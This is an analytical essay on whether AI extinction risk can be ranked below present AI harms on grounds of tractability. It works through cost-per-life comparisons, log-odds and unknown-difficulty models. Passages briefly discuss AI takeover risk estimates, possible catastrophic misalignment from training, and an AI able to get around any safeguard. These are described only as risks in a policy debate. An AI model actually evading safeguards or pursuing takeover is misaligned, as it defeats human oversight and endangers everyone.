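Suppose a billion dollars spent fighting surveillance did as much good as saving 20,000 lives. To match that, a billion dollars of extinction work would need to reduce the risk by only 0.00024 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier threshold. A skeptic who put the risk at 10% would have to believe that the money removes less than 0.0024% of it. If spending on surveillance does less good, the skeptic has to believe that extinction work is even less effective.

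Some arguments for pessimism about reducing extinction risk apply to the rival harms too. If companies won't adopt safety measures that reduce their profits or power, they may not give up profitable surveillance either. If governments can't agree to limit AI, it is unclear why they would limit tools for watching their own citizens. A skeptic can answer that courts already enforce discrimination law and that regulators can inspect hiring software today. Those are good reasons to think that work on bias is tractable, but the skeptic still has to compare its effects with a small reduction in the chance of everyone's death. There is no agreed rate for converting unfair rejections into lives, but anyone who ranks the two by good done per dollar is using some rate, whether or not they state it.

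It also matters whose money is being spent. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost under 400 billion dollars and expect it to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is up to 80,000 dollars per life saved worldwide, or up to 16,000 on their preferred estimate of 0.5 points. At either figure, a donor who counts everyone equally could rank the programme well below malaria nets.

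The American government uses a different standard. Its Department of Transportation values a statistical life, meaning one death prevented on average by slightly reducing many people's risk, at between 7 and 16.5 million dollars. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest value for a life and a steep discount for the delay, they find that this is worth 646 billion dollars, well above the programme's cost. The same programme could therefore rank low for an international donor and high for the American government. However, their result is weak evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most 10 billion dollars of the spending. They also support the 0.1-point figure only with a judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe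 in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours, and a tractability skeptic disputes that kind of estimate.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model that allows for this dispute. He assumes that the risk over the next decade is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year of GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, heavy spending is optimal. But the optimal amount is zero if the risk is a tenth as large, or if the risk is unchanged and spending is a fifth as effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life, and the optimal amount was zero in a third of them.

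The amounts Jones recommends look too high, at least in the March 2025 version. Under his central assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At his value of 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth about 33,000 dollars per person. With GDP at 85,000 dollars per person, the spending would cost about 134,000 dollars per person over the ten years. The model seems to count only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. Correcting this would raise the share of simulations in which spending nothing is best, so the paper is weaker evidence against the skeptic than its headline result suggests.

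*The Economics of p(doom)* leaves tractability out of its main comparison, which is between a world that faces the risk and one in which spending has removed it entirely. Growiec and Prettner find that even at a probability of 1%, which they take to match the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. They conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". A skeptic can agree that complete safety would be worth a tenth of consumption and still deny that it can be bought.

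### Duties to people already being harmed

Some skeptics may think that we have a duty to people whom AI is harming now, and that this duty comes first. They may not be comparing the good done per dollar at all.

The clearest case is a duty to stop doing wrong. A company whose hiring software rejects people because of their race has to fix it, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. We can judge this without estimating extinction risk or what research might achieve. But the company owes this duty to the people it has wronged, so it doesn't help a donor or a young researcher, who has wronged nobody, choose which problem to take up. The same duty could also apply to AI developers and extinction risk. If a company shouldn't harm job applicants, it presumably shouldn't expose everyone to a serious chance of death, and whether it is doing so depends on how likely extinction is.

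Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon make a broader argument. They object to adding up small benefits to many people until they outweigh a large benefit to one, and compare individual claims instead. On one version of this view, the strength of your claim to a policy depends on how much it lowers your own risk. GiveWell estimates that malaria medicine costs about $7 per child protected and $4,000 per life saved, so roughly 1 in 570 children who get the medicine survives because of it. The extinction work in the example would give each person on earth a 1 in 41,000 chance of being saved. Each child's claim is about 70 times as strong, and on this view it doesn't matter that 8.2 billion people have the weaker claim.

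This makes the skeptic's position much easier to hold. Extinction work would have to lower the risk by about 0.18 percentage points to give each person as strong a claim as the child has. A skeptic who puts the risk at 10% need only believe that the work would remove less than about 1.8% of it, instead of less than 0.024%. They still need an estimate of the two factors, but a much less extreme one. They also have to accept the uncomfortable implication that protecting a single child from a one-in-570 chance of death could take priority over work that would save 200,000 people in expectation.

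Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a different principle, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular people and companies to reduce a risk that officials can't substantiate to them. Someone applying the principle needs to show only that reasonable people can reject the existing estimates of the risk, and doesn't have to offer another. It is a serious objection to coercive restrictions, although people who think advanced AI might kill them could use the same principle against those who insist on building it. It has much less force against funding research, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

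A skeptic who relies on any of these principles may have a good reason to put present harms first, but it is not the reason they gave. To check whether tractability is really their reason, they could imagine that someone finds a cheap way to halve the extinction risk. If they would still rank that risk below biased hiring software, then either they think extinction is very improbable, as the critic suspected, or they are relying on a principle that has little to do with tractability.

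## Whether tractability can be judged separately from probability

The chance of extinction and the proportion of that risk that work would remove both depend on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and on how much work other people will do. The skeptic's defence treats the two estimates as separate, but someone who changes their mind about the difficulty or about how much others will do will usually have to revise both estimates.

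### Risk with and without other people's work

Suppose astronomers calculate from an asteroid's orbit that it has a 2% chance of hitting the earth. This is a baseline, the risk before anyone tries to reduce it, so the astronomers can revise it without consulting engineers. If engineers then build a spacecraft with a 90% chance of deflecting the asteroid, the risk falls to 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their 2024 essay on AI as Normal Technology that we can estimate asteroid risk because asteroids are a purely physical system. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The unknowns with AI are technological progress and governance, which are human activities. These activities include most of what people would do to make AI safe, so a forecast of extinction from AI usually already accounts for some of that work.

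In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by pursuing goals that conflict with ours, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. Shah was then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and longtermists are people who give great weight to the far future. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually and researchers would fix faults as they appeared, much as they had started a lot of research on fairness after noticing that AI systems were unfair. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he trusted that number less.

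Shah's 10% estimate therefore depends on other people fixing problems. A skeptic can't use his reasoning and also hold that safety work achieves nothing. They could consistently say that the work others will do anyway achieves a great deal and that the next dollar would add little. But that would mean the problem already gets enough attention, which is almost the opposite of saying that nobody can do anything about it.

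Readers can also easily lose track of which work a forecast includes. In the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, one reader noticed that Shah's 90% figure had appeared with three different conditions. The interviewer had asked about the outcome without "us doing safety research", one summary gave the condition as "without additional intervention", and another mentioned only intervention by current longtermists. Shah preferred the last, and added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. A longtermist donor can use a figure that leaves out only longtermists' extra work. If the figure left out everyone's work, the donor would first have to estimate how much of the risk other people will remove.

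A baseline with no safety work is hard even to describe, because developers want products that do what users ask and so do some of the work for profit. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that people in the field often debate whether this "really" was safety research. Without this training, the AI systems would have been different.

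A forecaster can instead specify a level of effort. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) for AI takeover, which people might survive. His estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under the most favourable plan to 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Someone who accepts these figures must think that effort affects the outcome. They may still doubt that a donor could move the world from one plan to another, since the plans differ in institutional support as well as spending.

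The relevant baseline for a donor choosing where to put the next dollar is the risk that would remain after everyone else's work. A low estimate of that risk might mean that the problem is easy, or that it is hard but others will solve it. A high estimate usually means that the forecaster expects others' work to fail, and the donor's extra work may fail for the same reasons. For example, an AI that could get around any safeguard could also get around one the donor funded. Many arguments that AI is dangerous are therefore also arguments that safety work is difficult.

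### The logistic success curve

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 MIRI dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes one way tractability and probability could be related. Amber has invested in a company that plans to make drones that buy and sell goods, but its boss doesn't take security seriously. She hopes some effort could raise the chance that the drones will be secure from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one, a few tactful tips might make success five times as likely, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to one, a chance of success that rounds to 0.0%.

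Coral thinks that looking for improvements makes much more sense for a project with a 15% chance of success. The same fivefold improvement in its odds would raise that chance to 47%. Yudkowsky later put humanity's prospects in the "basement of the logistic success curve", in a passage quoted in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this scale stretches out differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as big a move as going from 50% to 51%.

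In the logistic model, a given amount of work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, d, wherever they start:

new odds = old odds × e^(−d)

A shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 0.905. If the risk is 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.905, and the risk falls to 0.905/1.905, or 47.5%. The same shift has very different effects elsewhere:

| Risk before | Risk after | Absolute risk reduction | Relative risk reduction |
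|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 points | 9.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.86 points | 8.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 5.0% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.10 points | 0.1% |

For small shifts, the absolute reduction is roughly d × p × (1 − p), which is largest when the risk is 50%. The relative reduction is roughly d × (1 − p), which shrinks as the risk rises. On this model, someone who thinks work would remove only a tiny share of the risk must believe either that catastrophe is nearly certain (p is close to 1) or that the outcome hardly responds to effort (d is very small).

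Ann and Chloe from the earlier example both put the risk at 10%, but Ann thought that doubling the world's spending would remove 1% of that risk and Chloe thought 0.01%. If Chloe agreed with Ann about how far this would shift the log-odds, she would have to put the risk at 99.1% to arrive at 0.01%. Since she puts it at 10%, her pessimism must come almost entirely from believing that the extra spending would change the odds by only about one part in 9,000.

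The skeptic needs support for both beliefs, that catastrophe is nearly certain and that effort barely changes the odds. The first is a forecast, which the skeptic wanted to avoid making. Showing that effort barely changes the odds takes evidence about the research or about how companies and governments behave, and being agnostic about the risk doesn't provide that evidence.

In this model, however, tractability hardly depends on the size of the risk if the risk is below 10%, because 1 − p is then always between 0.9 and 1. A skeptic who is sure that the risk is in that range can judge tractability almost separately from probability.

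### Where the curve fails

Coral says that success often follows such a curve, but doesn't derive it. The curve is plausible for high risks when success takes several steps. Suppose survival requires developers to solve three independent problems, and they have a 10% chance of solving each. The chance of survival is then 0.1%. Solving the first problem for certain would raise it to 1%, solving the second would raise it to 10%, and solving the third would make survival certain. Solving the first barely changes the risk, but it means that solving the second raises the chance of survival by ten times as much as it otherwise would.

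The logistic model doesn't fit the asteroid case. A spacecraft with a 10% chance of deflecting the asteroid would cut a 1% risk of impact to 0.9% and a 99% risk to 89.1%. On the logistic model, work that cut a 1% risk to 0.9% would cut a 99% risk only to 98.9%. The model fails here because the chance of impact reflects our uncertainty about the orbit, which has no bearing on whether the spacecraft works. When the source of the danger is separate from what determines whether the remedy works, we can judge tractability and probability separately, as the skeptic wants to.

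The tractability of some work on AI may be judged separately from the probability of catastrophe. Whether states would keep to a halt in AI development depends more on politics than on how hard alignment is, although politicians who saw more danger might try harder. The two are much harder to separate for alignment research, because the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely catastrophe is and how much the research achieves.

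The curve also misleads when a credence averages over very different possibilities. Suppose a skeptic is 90% confident that the risk is one in 10,000 and 10% confident that it is 99.9%, so their overall credence is 10%. If work shifts the log-odds by 0.1 in either case, the overall risk falls by only 0.002 percentage points, about 1/450 of the table's figure for a 10% risk. If that shift cost a billion dollars, extinction work would rank just below the health programmes in the earlier comparison.

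This is a better version of the skeptic's position than Chloe's, because the skeptic no longer has to believe that work on the risk is exceptionally ineffective at changing the odds. It does require believing that advanced AI is almost certainly either very safe or fatal.

### Easy, intermediate and hard worlds

Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenario and to be unlikely to make much difference in the pessimistic one.

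Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the risk be zero in the easy world, 20% in the intermediate world and 100% in the hard world. A research programme removes a tenth of the risk in the intermediate world, taking it from 20% to 18%, and does nothing in the others. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how likely each world is:

| Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Overall risk | Absolute risk reduction | Relative risk reduction |
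|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 5% |
| 86% | 5% | 9% | 10% | 0.1 points | 1% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | 75% | 0.5 points | 0.7% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0.1 points | 10% |

The weights a person gives to the worlds determine both the risk and the tractability. The first three people agree that the risk is 10%, but their estimates of tractability range from 5% to zero because they disagree about how much of the risk comes from the intermediate world. The absolute reduction in risk depends only on the weight a person gives to that world. The person who puts the risk at 75% therefore has exactly as much reason to fund the programme as the first person, who puts it at 10%.

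If the programme costs a billion dollars, a skeptic who ranks it below the health programmes must give the intermediate world a weight of less than about 0.12%. They could give it up to 12% if they assume the programme removes only a thousandth of the risk there. But effort can prevent catastrophe in that world by definition, so they would need to explain why a billion dollars reduces the risk so little. They could argue that the solution costs vastly more, or that other people would have paid for the same work anyway.

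The zero for the hard world applies only to technical research. Anthropic wrote that its role there would be to collect evidence that safety techniques can't work and to "sound the alarm", so that institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. Suppose a billion dollars spent on this raised the chance of a successful halt by one percentage point. If someone gives the hard world a 10% probability, the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, about forty times the reduction needed to match the health programmes. The skeptic therefore has to be pessimistic about both research and politics in the hard world.

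Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used a later version of the scale in his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P vs NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he rates the problem no harder than the steam engine and expects them to succeed, though he says they could still fail. He thinks alignment could very possibly be as hard as Apollo and is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P vs NP. He therefore gives considerable weight to a world where a large effort could succeed. His opinion is weak evidence because he works for a company that has an interest in this being true. Even so, a skeptic who gives that world almost no weight needs an argument that he is wrong.

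The evidence so far does not show which world we are in. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He has since lowered this to 1–5% because larger pre-trained models have not become agents with goals of their own. He worried more about training AI by trial and error on long tasks such as running a business, which he gave a 20–25% chance of causing catastrophe. By late 2025, he thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to tell whether he was right. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the hardest worlds might look like easy ones until very powerful systems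 exist.

New evidence can also move the risk and the value of work in opposite directions. Suppose the person in the fourth row learns that alignment is easier than they feared, and moves 50 points of weight from the hard world to the intermediate one. Their estimate of the risk falls from 75% to 35%, but the programme now removes 1.5 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5. A skeptic who ranks extinction low because alignment looks hopeless should rank it higher after the same news, even though extinction has become less likely.

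## How low tractability can be when the difficulty is unknown

A skeptic who allows that extinction risk may be 10% but still ranks it low has to believe that a billion dollars would remove less than 0.024% of the risk. So low a figure is difficult to defend on the grounds that nobody knows how hard the problem is or whether it has a solution, because not knowing this leaves some chance that the problem is fairly easy.

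### Cotton-Barratt's model

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, Global Priorities Project, 2014) is about problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, or describing human values concretely. Such problems need to be solved only once, and no record of similar tasks shows how much work they will take. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate roughly what it would take.

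Suppose researchers solve the problem when total spending reaches some amount D, and nothing they do before then has any value. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for this degree of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 10 million to 100 million dollars, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

The simplest way to represent this ignorance is a log-uniform distribution. Pick the lowest plausible cost, x, and the highest, y, and give every tenfold range between them the same probability. On a logarithmic scale this looks like a flat box of width ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that a total of z dollars is enough is the fraction of the box that lies below z:

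chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, whatever z was, so every doubling inside the box raises the chance of success by the same amount. Going from 1 million dollars to 2 million helps as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, although the second step costs a thousand times more.

Now suppose that people have spent z dollars and failed. D must be larger than z, so only the part of the box between z and y is left, and its width is ln y − ln z. The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is then:

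1 / (z(ln y − ln z))

The chance that the next doubling solves it is ln 2 / ln(y/z), which depends only on how many times larger the highest plausible cost is than the amount already spent:

| Highest plausible cost, as a multiple of spending so far | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

Suppose that the world has spent 1 billion dollars on making advanced AI safe and that a solution would cost at most 1,000 billion. About ten doublings separate the two figures, so the next doubling, which costs another billion, has about a 10% chance of success. Raising the upper limit, as a skeptic might, lowers this chance only slowly because the chance depends on the limit's logarithm. To bring it down to 0.024% this way, the highest plausible cost would have to exceed current spending by a factor with more than 1,250 digits.

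A single best guess at the cost of solving a problem can mislead both campaigners and skeptics. finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that campaigners who estimate that the world is slightly short of the effort needed may conclude that one extra push will solve the problem. The more uncertain they are about the cost, the less likely their push is to make the difference. Cotton-Barratt replied that the same mistake can make people too pessimistic. A skeptic whose best guess is $500 billion will think the second billion is worthless, but it has some value if the true cost might be $2 billion.

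### If there may be no solution

The box contains only finite costs, so the model assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader asked how long one should practise a spell from Harry Potter before it works, Cotton-Barratt replied that you should multiply the result by the probability that the task is possible at all. In the example, the next billion dollars has a 10% chance of success if a solution exists within the thousand-billion-dollar limit. To bring the overall chance down to 0.024%, the skeptic must put the probability that such a solution exists at about 0.24%, which means being more than 99.7% sure that there is none.

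Strictly, q should be the share of the risk that comes from worlds where the problem is solvable, which may be much lower than the chance that it is solvable. In an example from finm, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles to give you. One pays 1,000 dollars but is practically impossible, and the other pays 1 dollar and is trivial. The average prize is about 500 dollars and your average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, but an attempt is worth at most about a dollar, because you almost certainly can't solve the valuable one.

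The same could be true of AI. Suppose the problem has a 90% chance of being soluble, which would make the risk 1%, and a 10% chance of being insoluble, which would make the risk 91%. The overall risk is 10%, but only 9% of that risk comes from the case where research could help, so q is 9%. This is still almost forty times the value the skeptic needs.

### From a solution to a lower risk

The 10% chance of success is also the share of the risk removed only if a solution would remove the whole risk, AI developers would be certain to adopt it, and nobody else would have found it in time. Relaxing these assumptions lowers the figure. The numbers below are invented, and all assume that the problem is soluble:

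| What we assume | Share of the risk that the next billion dollars removes |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 10% |
| A solution removes only half of the risk | 5% |
| Developers have a one-in-five chance of adopting it | 2% |
| Other people will bring total spending to 100 billion dollars in time | 0.43% |
| The solution is partial and adoption is uncertain | 1% |
| All three assumptions fail in these ways | 0.015% |

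If a solution is partial and developers may not adopt it, the skeptic needs q to be below 2.4% instead of 0.24%. That is easier to believe, but the skeptic must still be nearly certain that the problem is insoluble.

Other people's spending makes a much bigger difference. If they bring the total to 100 billion dollars, they have a two-thirds chance of solving the problem themselves. An extra billion then raises the total by only 1% and turns failure into success in about one case in 700. When all three assumptions fail, the result is below 0.024%, so the skeptic can rank extra work low without claiming that the problem is insoluble.

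This is a valid defence of the ranking, but it depends mostly on the belief that another 99 billion dollars will come, which in the framework's terms is a belief that the problem won't be neglected. The skeptic would also have to consider other ways to spend the money. Under the same assumptions, a billion dollars that raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 21% would remove about 0.36% of the risk, fifteen times the skeptic's limit.

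*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares early work with later work when a solution has to be ready by a deadline. At one extreme, early work doesn't affect how much others do, so its value depends on the total they will have done by the deadline, as in the table. At the other extreme, early work attracts more people, who attract others, so that doubling the total today also doubles it at the deadline. In the example, the extra billion would then remove about 1.1% of the risk even when all three assumptions fail. Cotton-Barratt considers both extremes unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them.

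He also concluded that work aimed at an early arrival of AI may be worth more than its probability suggests, because people will have done less by then. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates. Their median estimates made AI within twenty years about a fifth as likely as AI in the following fifty, yet the direct value of extra work on the early case came out about three times as high as for the later one. With only five to eight guesses for each quantity, this is weak evidence for the ratio, but it shows that short timelines, which people often cite as a reason for despair, can make additional funding more valuable.

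### Kwa's hundredfold range

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa uses similar reasoning to argue that problems differ much less in tractability than people suppose. His baseline is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks that a thousand times the resources would give people a much better chance than that even at very hard tasks, such as starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

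Most problems would therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling. The skeptic's 0.024% is about one-fortieth of the bottom of this range. Someone who accepts that figure must think that increasing spending a thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion, would have only about a 0.24% chance of success.

A commenter asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion. He replied that he was assuming a problem's tractability doesn't change much as it becomes less neglected, which implies the conclusion. His lower limit also rests on intuitions about tasks nobody has completed. So the range is useful for questioning a very low figure, but it isn't enough to refute a specific reason for one. Kwa makes exceptions for problems where returns are far from logarithmic, problems that may be insoluble in theory, and problems that nobody has a way to attack.

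### Returns that are not logarithmic

In a comment on Kwa's post, one reader described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure and one that those who know more should depart from. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion might have solved the problem, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't have, because $2 million couldn't have paid to distribute a vaccine to billions of people.

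A skeptic could argue that AI safety has a minimum cost too. They would need to say what the expensive part is, which is hard to do while claiming that nobody has any idea what a solution looks like. They would also have to show that total spending won't reach the minimum in time, because if it will, a dollar spent today counts towards that minimum.

In an essay on the limits of neglectedness, Feng argues that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, where early investment achieves little and large gains come later. Solar power needed factories, grid connections and years of experience before extra money had its full effect. If AI safety is similar, a small programme may achieve little, but the curve would justify either a large effort or none, and early money would help the field reach the stage where returns rise steeply.

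Kwa's example of a problem without diminishing returns is a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each truckload costs about the same to remove. Constant returns alone would not prove the skeptic's case. If a complete solution cost 1,000 billion dollars and every billion removed an equal share of the risk, one billion would remove 0.1%, about four times the skeptic's limit. The full cost would have to exceed about 4,000 billion dollars for one billion to remove less than that limit.

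Some evidence also supports the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources devoted to finding them have grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt shows that a field will tend to have logarithmic returns if it has many problems, their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. But these conditions may not hold for AI safety if one discovery matters much more than all the others. Also, a field that never made any progress wouldn't appear among the examples.

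The same selection problem affects the main alternative to the box, a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. With this distribution, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is α/z, where α describes how quickly problems tend to get solved. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a broad class of solved problems, but this leaves out the unsolved ones and so probably makes α too high. Correcting for this would help the skeptic, but the correction would have to be enormous, because an α of about 0.15 gives a 10% chance per doubling and the skeptic needs an α of about 0.00035.

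### Insoluble problems and problems with no attack

A proof that safe advanced AI is impossible would settle q. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but developers can choose to build programs that are easier to check. A skeptic would need a result that covers every system people might want to build and also rules out measures that only make catastrophe less likely. Without one, being 99.7% sure that there is no solution seems overconfident.

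A problem can also be solvable in principle but out of reach for now. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this by multiplying his estimate of tractability by a separate factor. His example is sending people to other stars, which is so hard that success soon isn't plausible. The range of spending that might solve such a problem should therefore not start anywhere near current spending.

The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not count them as important problems, because "we do not have an attack". Kwa adds that teleportation is impossible under physics as we now understand it, even if the true laws allow it. The best a teleportation researcher could do might be to study some branch of physics that could one day lead to a new theory, and this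 probably wouldn't work.

This exception fits the skeptic's case best, because it doesn't require a proof of impossibility or an estimate of the final cost. The skeptic has to show that AI safety researchers are in the position of the teleportation researcher, with no approach whose success would lower the risk and little prospect of finding one. The prospect of finding one matters because exploratory work can lower the risk indirectly. If a billion dollars had a 5% chance of turning up an approach that would remove 1% of the risk, the money would remove 0.05% in expectation, twice the skeptic's limit.

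### Evidence from failure and neglect

People have worked on AI safety for years without solving it. That is evidence that the problem is hard, but in Cotton-Barratt's model it doesn't make the next doubling of spending less promising. Suppose that at the outset the problem has a 50% chance of being soluble at a cost between $1 million and $1,000 billion, and that each doubling has a 2.5% chance of solving it. After a billion dollars without success, the chance that it is soluble falls to a third. But the failures have also ruled out half of the doublings, so if the problem is soluble, a solution is more likely to be close. The chance that the next doubling succeeds therefore rises to 3.3%.

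To be more pessimistic, the skeptic needs to know how people failed. Commenters on Kwa's post discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without success. One thought the next 100 hours would probably still have more than a 1% chance of solving it, since the student might find some trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student couldn't learn new material, because they would have already tried every tool they knew. A third thought a whole research field was more like a student who can keep learning.

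One of these commenters estimated that 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years would already have spent 100,000 hours on alignment, and noted that the field still had no consensus on a solution. But that is only about fifty person-years of full-time work, spread over what may be several different problems, so it is weak evidence of what a billion dollars would achieve.

Neglect can also be a sign of low tractability. Someone who investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors gave up because they couldn't find any organisations to fund. Feng notes that a lack of funding may reflect a lack of projects that can grow. A skeptic could claim that AI safety gets little money because experienced funders have looked at it and found nothing worth funding. They would need evidence that this is why funders stay away, since people also neglect problems that are unfamiliar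 or whose solutions would mostly benefit others. The claim is also incompatible with expecting other people to spend 99 billion dollars soon.

### Work that may do harm

The analysis so far has assumed that extra spending can't raise the risk. If it might, tractability can be very low even when the work has large effects. Suppose a policy either removes 1% of the risk or adds 1%. Its average reduction is below the skeptic's limit of 0.024% only if its chance of helping is less than 51.2%. If that chance is 55%, the policy removes 0.1% of the risk on average.

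A skeptic could reasonably think that some policies are this finely balanced. Another commenter on Kwa's post reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who makes grants in AI governance, said almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. The report is second-hand, but Muehlhauser's job is to find good interventions. Money for AI governance could still reduce the risk, because funders can choose which policies to support. If half of the available policies would remove 1% of the risk and the other half would add 1%, a funder who picked a good one 60% of the time would remove 0.2% on average. The skeptic must therefore claim that funders can hardly do better than chance, or that even the most promising policies are probably harmful.

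Some people would say they can't estimate the balance at all. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no reasonable way to tell whether an action's overall effects are good or bad. The same commenter gives the example of wild animals. A policy that changes their numbers may help or harm them overall, and we know little about how good their lives are. People have spent little on studying this, though, so research might resolve some of the uncertainty.

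Cluelessness doesn't support a low ranking. If someone can say only that the effect of a billion dollars would lie somewhere between removing 1% of the risk and adding 1%, then under maximality the work again ranks neither above nor below the health programmes. Those programmes also have unpredictable long-term effects, since the children they save will grow up, have families and influence their societies for decades. A skeptic who counts unknown consequences against work on AI has to count them against the health programmes too, or explain why they matter less there.

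## Whether estimates of what work can achieve are better grounded than estimates of the risk

Some skeptics decline to say how likely extinction is but are sure that extra work would hardly reduce it. If they allow that the risk may be 10%, they must be confident that a billion dollars would remove less than 0.024% of that risk. Such confidence is reasonable only if we know more about what work can achieve than about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in detail why we know so little about the risk, and we can ask the same questions about an estimate of what work can achieve.

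### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2024 essay on AI as Normal Technology, complain that people forget to ask for evidence for forecasts about AI, though they would ask for it if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A forecaster can support a probability by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a theory, or by pointing to a good record on other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction.

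Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

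In their example of deduction, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a theory like that about AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but these estimates don't address loss of control.

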